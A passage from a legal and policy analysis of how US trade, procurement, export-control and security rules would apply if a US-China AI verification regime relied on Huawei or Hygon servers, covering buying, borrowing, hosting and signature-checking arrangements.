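The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces as they stood in February 2026, cover hardware, software and services whose main purpose is to process, store, retrieve or communicate data electronically. That clearly includes servers and accelerator cards, so the dispute about "telecommunications equipment" does not matter here. An ICTS transaction can consist of buying, importing, installing or using such technology. "Dealing in" it includes receiving it, so a server that Beijing lent would count. Importing includes electronic transmission, so downloading Huawei's software counts too. Each update or repair can be a separate transaction, even if the owner bought the server before the rules existed.

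The rules apply only if the technology also comes from someone with ties to a foreign adversary. China, including Hong Kong and Macau, is on Commerce's list of adversaries, and any company headquartered there meets this test. Hygon therefore meets it regardless of Sugon's influence over the company. Chinese citizens and residents also meet it, unless they are US citizens or permanent residents. The rules would therefore probably cover a neutral chip that American and Chinese engineers designed together, even if neither Huawei nor Hygon took part. They would probably also cover an American server that a Chinese company maintained, because Commerce treats anyone who services or updates a product as a supplier of that product.

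Under 15 CFR 791.3, the Secretary can pursue a review if the transaction meets four conditions:

1. A person under US jurisdiction conducts it, or it involves property under US jurisdiction.
2. A foreign country or national has some interest in the property, which can be as indirect as an interest in a service contract.
3. Some part of the transaction takes place on or after 19 January 2021.
4. The technology is integral to one of several listed areas, among them critical infrastructure, AI, advanced computing, semiconductors and cybersecurity.

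Verification hardware in the United States would almost always meet all four conditions. The second might be arguable for a used server with no support contract, but the vendor's rights in the firmware would probably be a sufficient interest.

The rules exclude two kinds of transactions. First, the Secretary will not continue a review if the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American businesses, is reviewing or has finished reviewing the same transaction. This would rarely apply to the purchase of a server. Second, the rules exclude a US person's acquisition of the technology if it is authorized under a "U.S. government-industrial security program", which seems to mean the arrangements under which contractors do classified work. A contractor with a security clearance that bought a Huawei server for a classified verification project might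 qualify, but a university doing open research would not.

A review can start with a referral from another agency or on Commerce's own initiative. The Secretary then considers whether the transaction poses one of three risks:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information technology in the United States;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
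- any other unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

The last is broad enough to cover a Chinese processor that holds an American company's unreleased model. If the Secretary finds such a risk, Commerce consults other agencies and issues an initial determination. The parties can dispute the finding or propose ways to reduce the risk. The Secretary then seeks consensus among the agencies and issues a final determination that prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it with conditions. Violating the determination can bring civil or criminal penalties.

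Conditional permission would suit verification fairly well. Commerce could allow a Hygon server on condition that it stays disconnected from outside networks, American engineers inspect each firmware update, and the server leaves the country when the trial ends. But Commerce can amend or revoke its decisions at any time. The regulations also do not override other federal law, so permission from Commerce would not be a defense under Section 889.

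A project currently has no regular way to get this permission in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list a proposed licensing process for companies that want approval before a transaction, but Commerce does not expect to act on it within a year. The laboratory would have to either buy the server and accept the risk of a later review or talk to Commerce informally.

### Commerce's plans for data-centre equipment

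Commerce has used the power against one company and against a class of products. In June 2024 it barred Kaspersky Lab from selling antivirus software to Americans and, after a transition period, from updating it. A similar order against Hygon could leave existing servers in place but cut off their firmware updates, which would gradually make their attestations less believable. In January 2025 Commerce prohibited the import and sale of certain connected vehicles and parts linked to China or Russia. According to BIS's *Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS)*, this was the first final rule on a class of transactions.

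Rules on data centres seemed likely to follow soon. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) listed a planned rule on products and services for cloud computing and data centres. In its budget request the following June, BIS (2025) named data centres among the areas where it would use ICTS rules to restrict Chinese access.

Then relations with China improved. Before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, the administration shelved restrictions on selling Chinese equipment for US data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. Two of the report's sources said that after the October 2025 trade truce, managers told staff in the ICTS office to "focus on Iran and Russia". By July 2026, Commerce had moved its rule on data-centre transactions to the list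 of long-term actions, for which it expects no regulatory step within 12 months.

No such rule appears to have followed. But the planned rule is an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency responds to public comments, so Commerce could bring it back quickly. The two countries would probably sign an AI agreement when relations were good and Commerce was reluctant to offend China. If relations then worsened, a revived rule might block replacement verification hardware when the agreement was most useful.

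The next restriction on data-centre equipment may come from the FCC instead. Another Reuters report, in Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), described a draft FCC ban on importing new models of Chinese optical transceivers, the parts that connect data-centre machines to fibre-optic cables. The ban would not cover processors, but it could affect any large Huawei system whose racks depend on such parts. The sources said the FCC might change or drop it. The FCC has made so many rules of this kind for its Covered List that Jeydel, in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, questions the future of the ICTS office. Commerce does seem to have been sidelined in 2026, but its legal power is still wider than the FCC's, because it can restrict the use of a machine that has nothing to do with communications.

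### When the buyer is a federal agency

The ICTS rules do not seem to bind a federal agency directly. They define a person as an individual or entity, and an entity as a partnership, corporation, similar body or "other non-U.S. governmental organization". That last phrase could mean foreign government bodies or private organizations, but neither reading would cover a US agency.

But Commerce can review a transaction that involves property under US jurisdiction, whoever conducts it, and the rules list government facilities as an area of critical infrastructure. A company that sells or imports a server also counts as a person under the rules. If the Energy Department ordered a Hygon server through a reseller, Commerce could therefore prohibit the reseller from supplying it.

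Such a conflict is unlikely to go that far. The Secretary of Commerce must consult other agency heads, including the Secretaries of State and Defense, before making an initial determination, and all of them answer to the same president. A verification project with White House support should be able to settle an ICTS objection inside the government. A private laboratory working on its own would have much less protection.

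### The 2019 export listings

Commerce put Huawei and dozens of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List after federal prosecutors charged the company with violating US sanctions on Iran, among other offences. It later added more affiliates. Commerce listed Hygon as part of an action against Chinese supercomputing. Its main concern was that Sugon built high-performance computers for military users, and it linked Hygon to Sugon through ownership. The same notice listed two Chengdu Haiguang companies, joint ventures with AMD through which Hygon had obtained its x86 designs.

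The licence requirement for all these companies covers even ordinary items that Americans could normally ship to China without a licence, and Commerce generally presumes that it will refuse applications. The export regulations cover most goods, software and technology in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some items made abroad with American technology or equipment. "Technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a product. An American can export it in an email or a conversation, and explaining it to a Huawei engineer visiting Virginia on the company's behalf would probably count as an export too.

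Foreign partners in a verification project could also need US licences. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a June 2026 case against the German company Bosch. Two of its German subsidiaries had produced sensors and automotive software in plants that used equipment derived from American technology. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, so it needed US licences for goods made in Germany. Bosch paid about $36 million. A European laboratory that built a testing device for Huawei could be subject to the same rule.

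### What a verification project would send to the vendor

An American team can buy a Hygon server, study it in Virginia and report only to the US government without exporting anything. But a verification regime needs the vendor to fix the flaws the team finds and adapt the machine to the agreed tests, which means sending the vendor information. The table gives judgements of the likely legal position in typical cases where that information is unpublished.

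| Step | What the vendor receives | Does the Entity List require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | Questions and findings that explain how American engineers analysed the chip | Probably |
| Bug report | A description of the flaw, perhaps with code that exploits it | Probably for Hygon; sometimes not for Huawei |
| Joint testing | Test programs and instructions | Yes |
| Reference design | Specifications or circuit designs for a part that the vendor should add | Yes |
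| Key ceremony | Procedures, software and perhaps American security devices | Yes, for most of these |

A key ceremony is a witnessed procedure for creating a root key, meant to convince everyone present that nobody kept a copy. American witnesses could watch one at Huawei without exporting much. They would need a licence for any American device they brought to generate the key and left there. A public key, a random number or a test score is harder to classify. Huawei couldn't learn how to develop or make anything from them, so they are probably not "technology", but a cautious project team would ask BIS.

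Since August 2020, Commerce has allowed people to tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its products without a licence, provided the research is critical to keeping existing, fully operational networks and equipment reliable. Reporting a flaw in a Huawei server that data centres already use might qualify, but reporting one in a prototype built for a treaty probably would not. Hygon's entry does not appear to contain a similar exemption.

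Publishing is a more general way to avoid the licence requirement. The export regulations do not cover most technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, although extra conditions apply to some encryption code. If the project published its test program, Hygon could download it. Both governments would want to read the code anyway. But a developer who knew every question on a safety test could train a model to pass it. The project could therefore publish the program but keep the questions secret, encrypting them so that only the approved program could read them. Publishing a bug report is riskier because attackers could use the flaw before the vendor fixed it.

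Commerce also lets Americans share some technology with listed companies while developing technical standards intended for publication. The exemption covers less sensitive technology and some cryptography, which might be enough to develop a common attestation format, but it would not cover the circuit design of an advanced processor.

The Entity List requirement applies only when a listed company is a party to the transaction, for example as the buyer or end user. If an American laboratory sent its test program to an unlisted Chinese data centre that owned Huawei servers, Huawei would not necessarily be a party. Other export controls might still apply. The laboratory would also have a problem if it knew that the data centre would pass the program to Huawei. The data centre is quite likely to do this if the program does not work the first time.

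### The warning about Ascend chips

General Prohibition 10 of the export rules can restrict buying and using Chinese chips, which the Entity List does not. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use, lend, transport or service an item subject to the regulations while knowing that a violation involving the item has occurred or is about to occur. Lawyers compare it to the rule against handling stolen goods.

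On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance that applied this prohibition to China's advanced AI chips. BIS reasoned that a fast chip designed by a Chinese company can be subject to US export rules if a foundry makes it with equipment derived from American technology, and that the foundry may then need a licence to deliver it to the designer. BIS considered it likely that companies had made such chips without the required licences. It said it would presume that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D fall under the prohibition.

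When BIS first announced the guidance, it said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced this statement with a warning about the risks of using them. Miller & Chevalier likewise describe the guidance as flagging a risk of potential violations. Anyone who uses one of the named models has to be able to rebut the presumption, but the guidance does not ban every Ascend chip.

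An American AI company that rented time on Ascend 910C cards in China to run an agreed safety test would be using the chips, and because the guidance is public, it would struggle to argue that it did not know of a problem. BIS advises companies to confirm with their supplier that licences covered both the transfer of the design to the foundry and the transfer of the finished chip back to the designer. Huawei is unlikely to have such licences. The American company would need authorization from BIS, or it would risk fines, loss of its export privileges and, in a serious case, criminal prosecution.

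The 910C also shows that the US rules are inconsistent. Having Taiwanese dies helps a card avoid the restrictions in Section 5949 but not those in General Prohibition 10, because TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei by then and its dies probably reached the 910C through a violation too.

The guidance does not name the newer Ascend 950, but BIS did not present its list as complete. The guidance covers Chinese chips fast enough to fall under export classification 3A090, which describes advanced AI chips. One threshold in that classification is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Huawei announced a speed of about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision for the Ascend 950, which gives

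1,000 × 8 = 8,000.

The chip is therefore well over the threshold, and an American user should assume that the same presumption applies.

Server processors such as Kunpeng and Hygon's are much slower at this kind of arithmetic and generally fall outside 3A090, so the presumption does not cover them. The prohibition still applies if the user knows of a violation. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A verification project would want to know who made the processor, both for security and to comply with Section 5949. But if it found that SMIC had made a Kunpeng processor for Huawei without a licence, it could no longer lawfully use the machine without authorization.

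A company's internal findings can count against it, as they did in the case against Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software. According to Miller & Chevalier, Cadence's lawyers had identified warning signs that a Chinese customer was an alias for a listed military university. The company worked to end that relationship but later exported to another associated entity, and BIS treated those later exports as violations of General Prohibition 10. Penalties and forfeitures totaled $140 million for the whole case, which also covered other unlicensed exports.

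The guidance is somewhat more lenient toward researchers. BIS indicated that it would not pursue people who obtain one of these chips solely for technical analysis or evaluation of what the chip can do, such as destructive testing. A laboratory that opened an Ascend card to examine its circuits would clearly qualify. One that studied whether the card's attestations could be forged would probably qualify too, but running a treaty's safety tests on the card every month would go beyond evaluating the chip. This is also only a statement about enforcement, which BIS could withdraw.

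China's commerce ministry objected to the guidance and warned that anyone who helps carry it out might violate China's law against foreign sanctions. A company that operated verification sites in both countries could therefore face US penalties for using the chips and Chinese penalties for refusing to use them.

### Joint companies and neutral sites

The two governments might try to avoid the listings by creating a new company to make the verification hardware. Whether that works depends partly on the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025 and has since suspended. Before the rule, the Entity List requirement applied only to listed companies and addresses, so an unlisted subsidiary was not automatically covered. The rule extended the requirement to any foreign company that listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Commerce wanted to close a loophole, as Axios'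 *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* explains, while critics warned that companies would struggle to trace who owns their business partners.

BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of the trade truce. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again. Its return would not change Hygon's own position, because Commerce lists Hygon by name, but would matter a great deal for a joint company.

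The rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners. If Huawei held 30% of a joint company, the rule would cover the company if Hygon held 20%, making exactly 50% in total, but not if Hygon held 19%. While the suspension lasts, the project could send technology to the company in either case without an Entity List licence, provided that the company did not pass it on to Huawei or Hygon. That condition would be hard to meet if Huawei or Hygon engineers did the design work. Keeping the listed firms' combined share below half would keep the company outside the rule if it returns, which may well happen during the company's life.

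Putting the machines in a third country would not avoid American export rules either, at least if they contain advanced American chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it excludes certain users headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rule also controls the use of these chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent the use of remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

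A joint inspectorate that wanted to use Nvidia and Huawei machines together in Singapore would therefore probably need a licence for the Nvidia machines. A short safety test on a Chinese company's model may not count as significant computing, but repeating a large part of a training run to check the run's size might.

The November rule could also affect a neutral chip. Certain advanced logic chips are presumed to be controlled AI chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome this presumption when BIS has not approved or authorized the chip's designer. A new US-Chinese design team would start without approval or authorization. It could avoid much of this problem by using an older manufacturing process, which might be good enough for a processor that only measures programs and signs reports.

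### The licence exception for governments

The ICTS rules seem to exclude federal agencies from their definition of a person, but the export regulations expressly include government agencies in theirs. An American inspector who carries equipment to China on official business therefore needs a license or an exception. The usual exception is License Exception GOV, in section 740.11.

License Exception GOV lets a US agency export items for its own official use. It also covers an agency's exports to carry out a program with foreign governments, if the program is authorized by law and the president controls it by other means. A lawful verification program with China would fit this description well. Contractors who support the agency can also use the exception while performing their contracts. GOV does not override statutes, so an agency could not use it to avoid a ban Congress had imposed.

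Under GOV, exporters can send certain equipment without a licence to the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom, the European nuclear body, for nuclear safeguards, and to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for its inspections. These provisions are useful precedents because they show that Commerce has already written export rules to meet inspectors' needs. But they cover only the organizations they name, so a new AI inspectorate could not rely on them until Commerce amended the section.

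Part 744 of the regulations bars the use of licence exceptions for transactions with an Entity List company unless that company's entry allows it, and neither Huawei's nor Hygon's entry appears to allow GOV. GOV still works for equipment that stays with American officials. For example, an inspector could take a laptop to a data centre in Guizhou, check the attestations of the Huawei servers there and bring the laptop home. But if the check failed because of a bug in Huawei's firmware, the inspector would probably need a licence to give Huawei's engineers the unpublished program that revealed the bug.

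## Buying, borrowing, hosting or only checking signatures: what each arrangement would trigger

An American inspector who takes a laptop to Guizhou and brings it home has not bought, borrowed or imported anything Chinese. Other ways of relying on a Huawei or Hygon machine involve more of the acts that US law restricts. Four arrangements cover most of the plausible designs:

1. An agency buys the servers and runs them at a US site.
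2. China, or an international body, lends the servers free of charge for use in a US facility.
3. The servers stay in China under Chinese ownership, and a US agency receives their attestations and checks them with its own software.
4. A US AI company or cloud provider that holds federal contracts hosts the servers.

Which rules an arrangement triggers depends mostly on five verbs: obtain, use, import, deal in and export. An answer below is "clear" if the text of a rule or a published ruling settles it, and "arguable" if a competent lawyer could defend either side. It is "open" if it depends on a decision nobody has made or a fact nobody has published, such as which foundry makes Hygon's processors.

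### An agency buys the servers

Buying hardware plainly counts as obtaining it. For a Huawei server, the remaining question under Section 889 is whether it is telecommunications equipment, which is arguable. A rack with Huawei switches clearly includes such equipment. Section 889 clearly does not cover a Hygon server itself unless the Defense Secretary makes a finding against the company. It is unclear whether Section 5949 will cover the Hygon server from December 2027.

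Part B separately bars an agency from contracting with an entity that uses Huawei telecommunications equipment for any purpose, and a Chinese chip company would find it very hard to state that it uses none. The agency therefore probably can't buy a Hygon server from Hygon, even though no rule stops it from owning one. It could buy from an American reseller that uses no Huawei equipment, because Part B applies only to the company that signs the contract. The agency would also need to get firmware support through the reseller.

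The agency's own officials could also block the purchase. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* (2018), the head of an agency can exclude a supplier after the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly find a significant supply chain risk. This power expires at the end of 2033. For larger purchases, the Trade Agreements Act generally limits agencies to products from the United States and listed partner countries, which do not include China. The Act has an exception for products that agencies can't get elsewhere.

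The agency would use the servers as well as obtain them, which matters under General Prohibition 10. That export rule restricts handling items involved in a violation, and it applies to agencies. The presumption of a violation is clear for the three Ascend models named in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). Whether the guidance also covers Hygon's data-centre GPUs depends on their speed, which is unresolved.

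Importing the hardware is the easiest part because the FCC exempts equipment for the government's exclusive use. The ICTS rules probably do not bind the agency, but they clearly bind its reseller, and Commerce could block the sale.

### China lends the servers free of charge

Borrowing a machine for free does not seem to count as "procuring" it. The FAR defines an acquisition as getting supplies or services by contract, with appropriated funds, through purchase or lease, and a free loan from Beijing uses no appropriated funds.

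Paying nothing does not guarantee this result, however. NASA once got an astronaut a seat on a Russian Soyuz spacecraft through a contract with Axiom Space, the company that held the rights to the seat. NASA paid no money and instead provided services from its commercial crew programme. *The Space Contract*, an article from NCMA, the professional association for contract managers, calls the deal a "no-exchange-of-funds acquisition". If the United States lent China ten Nvidia machines and borrowed ten Huawei machines in return, the exchange would look rather similar. The two governments could reduce the risk by making the exchange under an agreement between themselves, without a contract with any company.

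The remaining question is whether "obtain" covers anything that "procure" does not. Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* reproduces the conference report on Section 889, which describes the House bill as covering what agencies "procure or obtain" and the Senate version as covering "procurement". The final law has both verbs, and the conferees did not explain why. The inclusion of both is some evidence that "obtain" adds something, but drafters often use two verbs where one would do.

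The later American Security Drone Act, printed just before Section 889 in the U.S. Code's *Specific Types of Contracts* (2023), bars agencies from procuring certain Chinese drones and separately bars them from operating such drones, which covers a borrowed one. Section 889 has no ban on operating equipment, so "obtain" is the only word in Part A that could cover a borrowed server. A lawyer for the project would argue that Congress left a gap. A lawyer on the other side would argue that a compromised server is equally dangerous whether or not the agency paid for it, and that Congress included "obtain" to prevent this kind of evasion. The second argument seems better if the agency takes the machine and runs it for its own purposes, but the question remains arguable under both Section 889 and Section 5949.

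The agency has a stronger position if it never takes possession of the hardware. For example, Chinese technicians might keep the keys to a locked cage while the agency supplied only floor space and electricity. The agency would then have obtained at most the results. This arrangement would resemble the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues describe, with China as the verifying state. But the FCC's exemption for exclusive government use might not apply, which would be a problem for a Huawei server but not for an authorized Hygon one.

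Who signs the loan agreement also matters. Part B bars an agency from entering into "a contract" with an entity that uses covered equipment, and Congress did not expressly limit the word to purchases. A free loan contract with Huawei would therefore be covered, and one with Hygon probably would be too. An agreement with the Chinese government or an international body is safer, because lawyers do not ordinarily treat an agreement under international law as this kind of contract.

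An international body should also check where its money came from. According to the National Institutes of Health's grant terms, *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Equipment or Services*, the ban on buying covered equipment with federal grants applies to subrecipients as well as recipients. A body that bought Huawei servers with a US federal grant and lent them to an American laboratory would breach that ban if the servers are covered. Buying them with another member's contribution would avoid that breach.

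An agency also needs legal authority to accept free equipment. NASA's statute lets it accept "unconditional gifts or donations" of services, money or property, but a machine that the agency must return and may not open is hardly an unconditional gift. Other agencies' gift statutes are worded differently, so negotiators should compare them when choosing the host agency. Free repairs by Chinese engineers raise a related issue, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to accept voluntary services. Agencies usually deal with this by getting a written promise that nobody will ask for payment later.

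Returning a borrowed server could also create an export problem. US export rules cover nearly everything physically in the United States, including foreign products, so sending a server back to Huawei or Hygon would clearly require a licence, even though the company made it. If the Chinese government had lent the machine and took it back, the listed company might not be a party to the return. A fast Ascend card would still need a licence, because the United States restricts exports of such chips to China. It might be simpler to agree in advance that the United States will destroy the machines, which would also prevent any model weights left in them from reaching China.

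### The machines stay in China and the agency checks their signatures

Only checking signatures has the best chance of being lawful under current rules. Suppose a State Department official sends a random number to a Huawei server in Guizhou. The server runs the agreed test and returns a signed report, the official's own software checks it, and neither side pays the other.

Neither Section 889 nor Section 5949 forbids an agency from trusting a signature from Chinese hardware, but the agency could still break either law in how it gets the signature. The agency has clearly not obtained the server, which belongs to someone else on another continent, and it has not imported a device, so the FCC's equipment rules clearly do not apply. But Part A also covers a "service" that uses covered equipment as an essential component, and the Huawei processor is certainly essential to the signature.

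This is arguably a service, because a machine did work at an American's request and the American received the result. Agencies pay cloud companies for the same thing. The absence of a price does not rule this out, because Part A also covers services that an agency obtains without buying them.

One good reason not to treat the test as a service to the US is that China would run it to meet its own obligation under the agreement. The US official would receive evidence that China had complied, much as Washington received recordings of Russian missile flight tests under the New START nuclear treaty. Few people would have called that a service. The comparison is limited, because no such purchasing ban covered Russian recording equipment, so nobody had to decide whether Russia was providing a service.

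Second, treating every useful message as a service would have absurd results. An email from a Chinese ministry to an American embassy probably passes through Huawei switches, which are undoubtedly telecommunications equipment and essential to its delivery. If receiving data produced on or carried by Huawei equipment counted as obtaining a service, agencies would violate Section 889 whenever they opened such an email, which Congress can hardly have meant. An attestation differs from an email in that the agency asks for a computation, but it is much closer to an email than to a cloud contract.

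An agency that receives attestations without a contract is therefore probably not obtaining a service. This is open to dispute for Huawei, since no court or agency appears to have ruled on it. The agency's position is stronger for Hygon, because the server itself is not covered and only Huawei parts elsewhere in the data centre could raise the question.

The strength of this position depends on the regime's design. If American officials could run any program they liked on the Guizhou server at any hour, they would be getting free computing, which fits the word "service" well. The word would be a poor description of an arrangement in which China ran a fixed set of tests on a fixed schedule and sent the reports to every party.

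Even the random number could come from a public source. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a new random value every minute through its beacon. A Chinese machine could include the latest value in each signed report to show that it had not produced the report before that minute. The US official would then never have to send the machine anything. This would also help with the ban on products that use SMIC chips in critical systems, since the checking computer would only be reading a file. However, the US side could no longer make surprise requests. The parties would also need delivery deadlines, because the value shows only the earliest time the machine could have signed the report.

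#### How a contract changes the answer

If the agency pays the data centre for attestations, most of the arguments above no longer apply. The agency has procured a service, and calling the contract something else would not change that. Szeliga's *Alternative Agreements for Research and Development with NASA* explains that the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act requires a procurement contract when the main purpose is to acquire supplies or services for an agency's direct benefit or use. A signed report on whether China is cheating directly benefits the agency.

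Whether Part A bars the contract would still depend on whether Huawei's server is telecommunications equipment, but Part B makes that question almost irrelevant. Part B bars an agency from contracting with an operator that uses Huawei networking equipment, whatever the equipment is for, and the operator of a large Chinese data centre very probably uses some. A contract could therefore be unlawful even if every server that produces an attestation comes from Hygon, which Section 889 does not name.

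From December 2027, Section 5949 will probably also bar the contract if SMIC made the processors. A contracting officer is unlikely to read the definition in the U.S. Code as covering only services that SMIC itself provides. The grammar allows that reading, but it would let an agency rent SMIC processors freely from any other company.

Hiring an American company to collect and check the attestations avoids a contract with the Chinese operator but moves the risk to the American company. Part B applies to a contractor that uses a service that itself uses covered equipment, and the FAR Council reads the current interconnection exception as not protecting such use. Having government employees do the checking would be safer. If the agency needs outside engineers, it could hire them to write the software and have officials run it.

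The United States might instead contribute to the regime's general costs through an international body. That looks less like buying a service, particularly if every member pays a share and receives the same reports. This is arguable, so the agreement should not tie American payments to the number of attestations delivered.

#### Use, dealing in and export

Under the export rules, "use" mainly means operating, installing and maintaining an item. An official who reads a report from an Ascend card is probably not using the card, but one who controls what the card runs might be. Whether an official is using the hardware is arguable for Huawei's Ascend cards and open for Hygon's accelerators.

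The agency probably isn't a "person" under the ICTS rules. A private institute that did the checking would be, though it is arguable whether it would be "dealing in" a Chinese data service. Whoever does the checking should write their own software for it, because a private institute that downloaded the vendor's tool would clearly be importing Chinese technology. Huawei's public key is only a number, which the Chinese government could send on paper.

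Sending Huawei or Hygon an unpublished test program would clearly require an export licence, but the US government has granted licences before. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* reports that the first Trump and Biden administrations allowed more than $60 billion in transactions between American firms and Huawei.

### A federal contractor hosts the machines

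A verification regime might put Chinese machines in the data centres of the American companies it checks, which develop or run the largest models and also sell to the government. Hosting the machines is risky for these companies under Part B. The standard clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, applies Part B to a contractor's use of equipment "regardless of whether that use is in performance of work under a Federal contract".

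Suppose a cloud company hosts one Huawei rack in Iowa so that Chinese inspectors can check an AI model. The company also runs hospital records for the Department of Veterans Affairs and email for the Interior Department, and the rack has no connection to either system. If hosting the rack counts as using it, neither department may sign a new contract with the company or extend an existing one.

Part B does not automatically end existing contracts, but the company could lose much of its federal business within a year, because federal service contracts commonly run for a year at a time with options to extend. The company would also have to report the rack to contracting officers within one business day of identifying it as covered equipment, and follow up within ten. When bidding for new work, it would have to disclose its use of the rack. The contracting officer would then have to choose another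 bidder or seek a waiver, which the FAR Council expected to take at least a few weeks.

A company would take a legal risk if it privately decided that the rack was not covered and said nothing. According to the FAR Council, an inaccurate statement is a breach of contract that can lead to termination and financial consequences. The American Bar Association's *Mind Your Due Diligence* also warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Employees can bring such cases themselves and keep part of the money. Reckless disregard of the truth counts as knowledge, and a company that hosts a Huawei rack under a public agreement would struggle to argue that it had looked for such equipment and found none.

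It is arguable whether hosting counts as "use". A company that rents out floor space does not normally use its tenant's computers, and here the Chinese inspectors would operate the machine. However, the FAR Council considers a contractor to be using covered equipment if it gets its internet connection through that equipment, even when someone else owns and runs it, which suggests a broad reading. Hosting is also not among the five activities that the Council proposed in 2026 to exclude from "use". The host would have a reasonable case that it was not using the rack if the rack were isolated from the host's network and served only the inspectors. If the company's own model ran on the rack, the government could argue that the company was using the machine to meet its legal obligations.

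An AI developer could also be exposed, even if it owns no Chinese hardware. If it sends its model to a Huawei machine in someone else's data centre for an agreed test, it is arguably using a service that uses covered equipment. The regime could protect the host but leave the developer at risk.

Part B binds only the entity that signs the federal contract, so a company could put the machines in a subsidiary with no federal business. The subsidiary's own use of them would then not count against the parent. But if the parent acted through the subsidiary, for example by sending its models to the subsidiary's Huawei rack, the same argument about use would apply to the parent.

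Hygon machines carry much less legal risk for a contractor than Huawei machines. Part B clearly does not cover them unless the Defense Secretary makes a finding, the server contains Huawei networking parts, or the Chinese team brings Huawei switches. The FCC is also much more likely to authorize them. Whichever vendor made the server, a private host clearly uses and deals in foreign technology under the ICTS rules, so Commerce could order it to stop. The host would also need an export licence to give the vendor unpublished technical help during installation.

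### Security rules that apply even when nobody buys anything

Even if no purchasing ban applies, an agency may be unable to use the hardware. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires agencies to protect their information and the systems they use, regardless of who owns the equipment, including systems that contractors or other organizations operate on their behalf. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Information Security and Supply Chain Security* likewise defines information technology to include equipment that an agency uses directly, so an order to remove a supplier's technology from agency systems could cover a borrowed server.

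Before an agency puts a system into operation, a senior official must review its risks and sign an authorization to operate. No rule automatically bars the official from authorizing a Huawei or Hygon server. But the official would have to accept in writing the risk of using hardware from a company that other parts of the government have called a threat. Many officials would refuse, and the agency probably could not get the authorization without replacing them. In practice, the need for this authorization may be a bigger obstacle than some of the statutes.

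The project can make authorization easier by treating the machine as a separate system, with no connection to the agency's network and a physical limit on what leaves the room. But it has little control over the value of the machine's contents, and agencies classify systems by how much harm a leak or failure would cause. A machine that holds a company's unreleased model would therefore need stronger safeguards than one that checks public data.

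In arrangement 3, the computer that receives the signatures needs authorization, but the Chinese server probably does not. China operates it to meet its own obligations, not on the agency's behalf. A contract would weaken this argument, because the operator would then be working for the agency. The official would still have to consider the incoming files, since an adversary could send a malformed attestation that exploits a bug in the checking software. The agency should therefore open attestations on an isolated machine.

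#### Validated cryptography and the Chinese algorithms

Agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use a product validated under Federal Information Processing Standard 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results. The product must use NIST-approved algorithms. NIST treats data protected only by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected.

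China's standard algorithms are SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. NIST has not approved them, so they cannot meet the federal requirement, although they appear in international standards and their absence from NIST's list does not mean that anyone has broken them. Hygon's confidential computing relies on these algorithms, so an agency's secret model inside a Hygon enclave would count as unencrypted under the federal rules, however good the encryption was. Huawei's Kunpeng processors can also run NIST-approved algorithms such as AES, but Huawei would still have to get the particular product validated, which involves showing its design and source code to a laboratory.

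For arrangements 1 and 2, the agency could protect the model by other means, such as guards and a sealed room, and claim no protection from the Chinese encryption. China could still trust the machine's attestations. This seems lawful because the requirement applies when the agency relies on cryptography for protection, but the agency would have to get the model into the room safely, using an American product to decrypt it at the last moment.

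In arrangement 3 the agency only checks an SM2 signature, and it is arguable whether the rules apply. They might, because the agency relies on the signature to know that a report is genuine, which is a security purpose. But the signature protects a Chinese statement before it reaches the agency, and checking it is closer to examining evidence than to protecting federal information. Once the report arrives, the agency can store it under its own validated cryptography. Negotiators could avoid the argument by having the Chinese machine sign each report twice, once with SM2 and once with a NIST-approved algorithm.

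#### National security systems

The rules become stricter if the system supports intelligence or military missions. FISMA leaves the security of these systems largely to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Agency (NSA) sets most of the cryptographic requirements. Commercial security products must generally pass an evaluation that the NSA accepts. The NSA's list of permitted algorithms is shorter than NIST's and does not include the Chinese algorithms. The NSA's schedule also calls for products bought from January 2027 onward to support quantum-resistant algorithms. SM2 would not qualify because a large quantum computer could forge its signatures.

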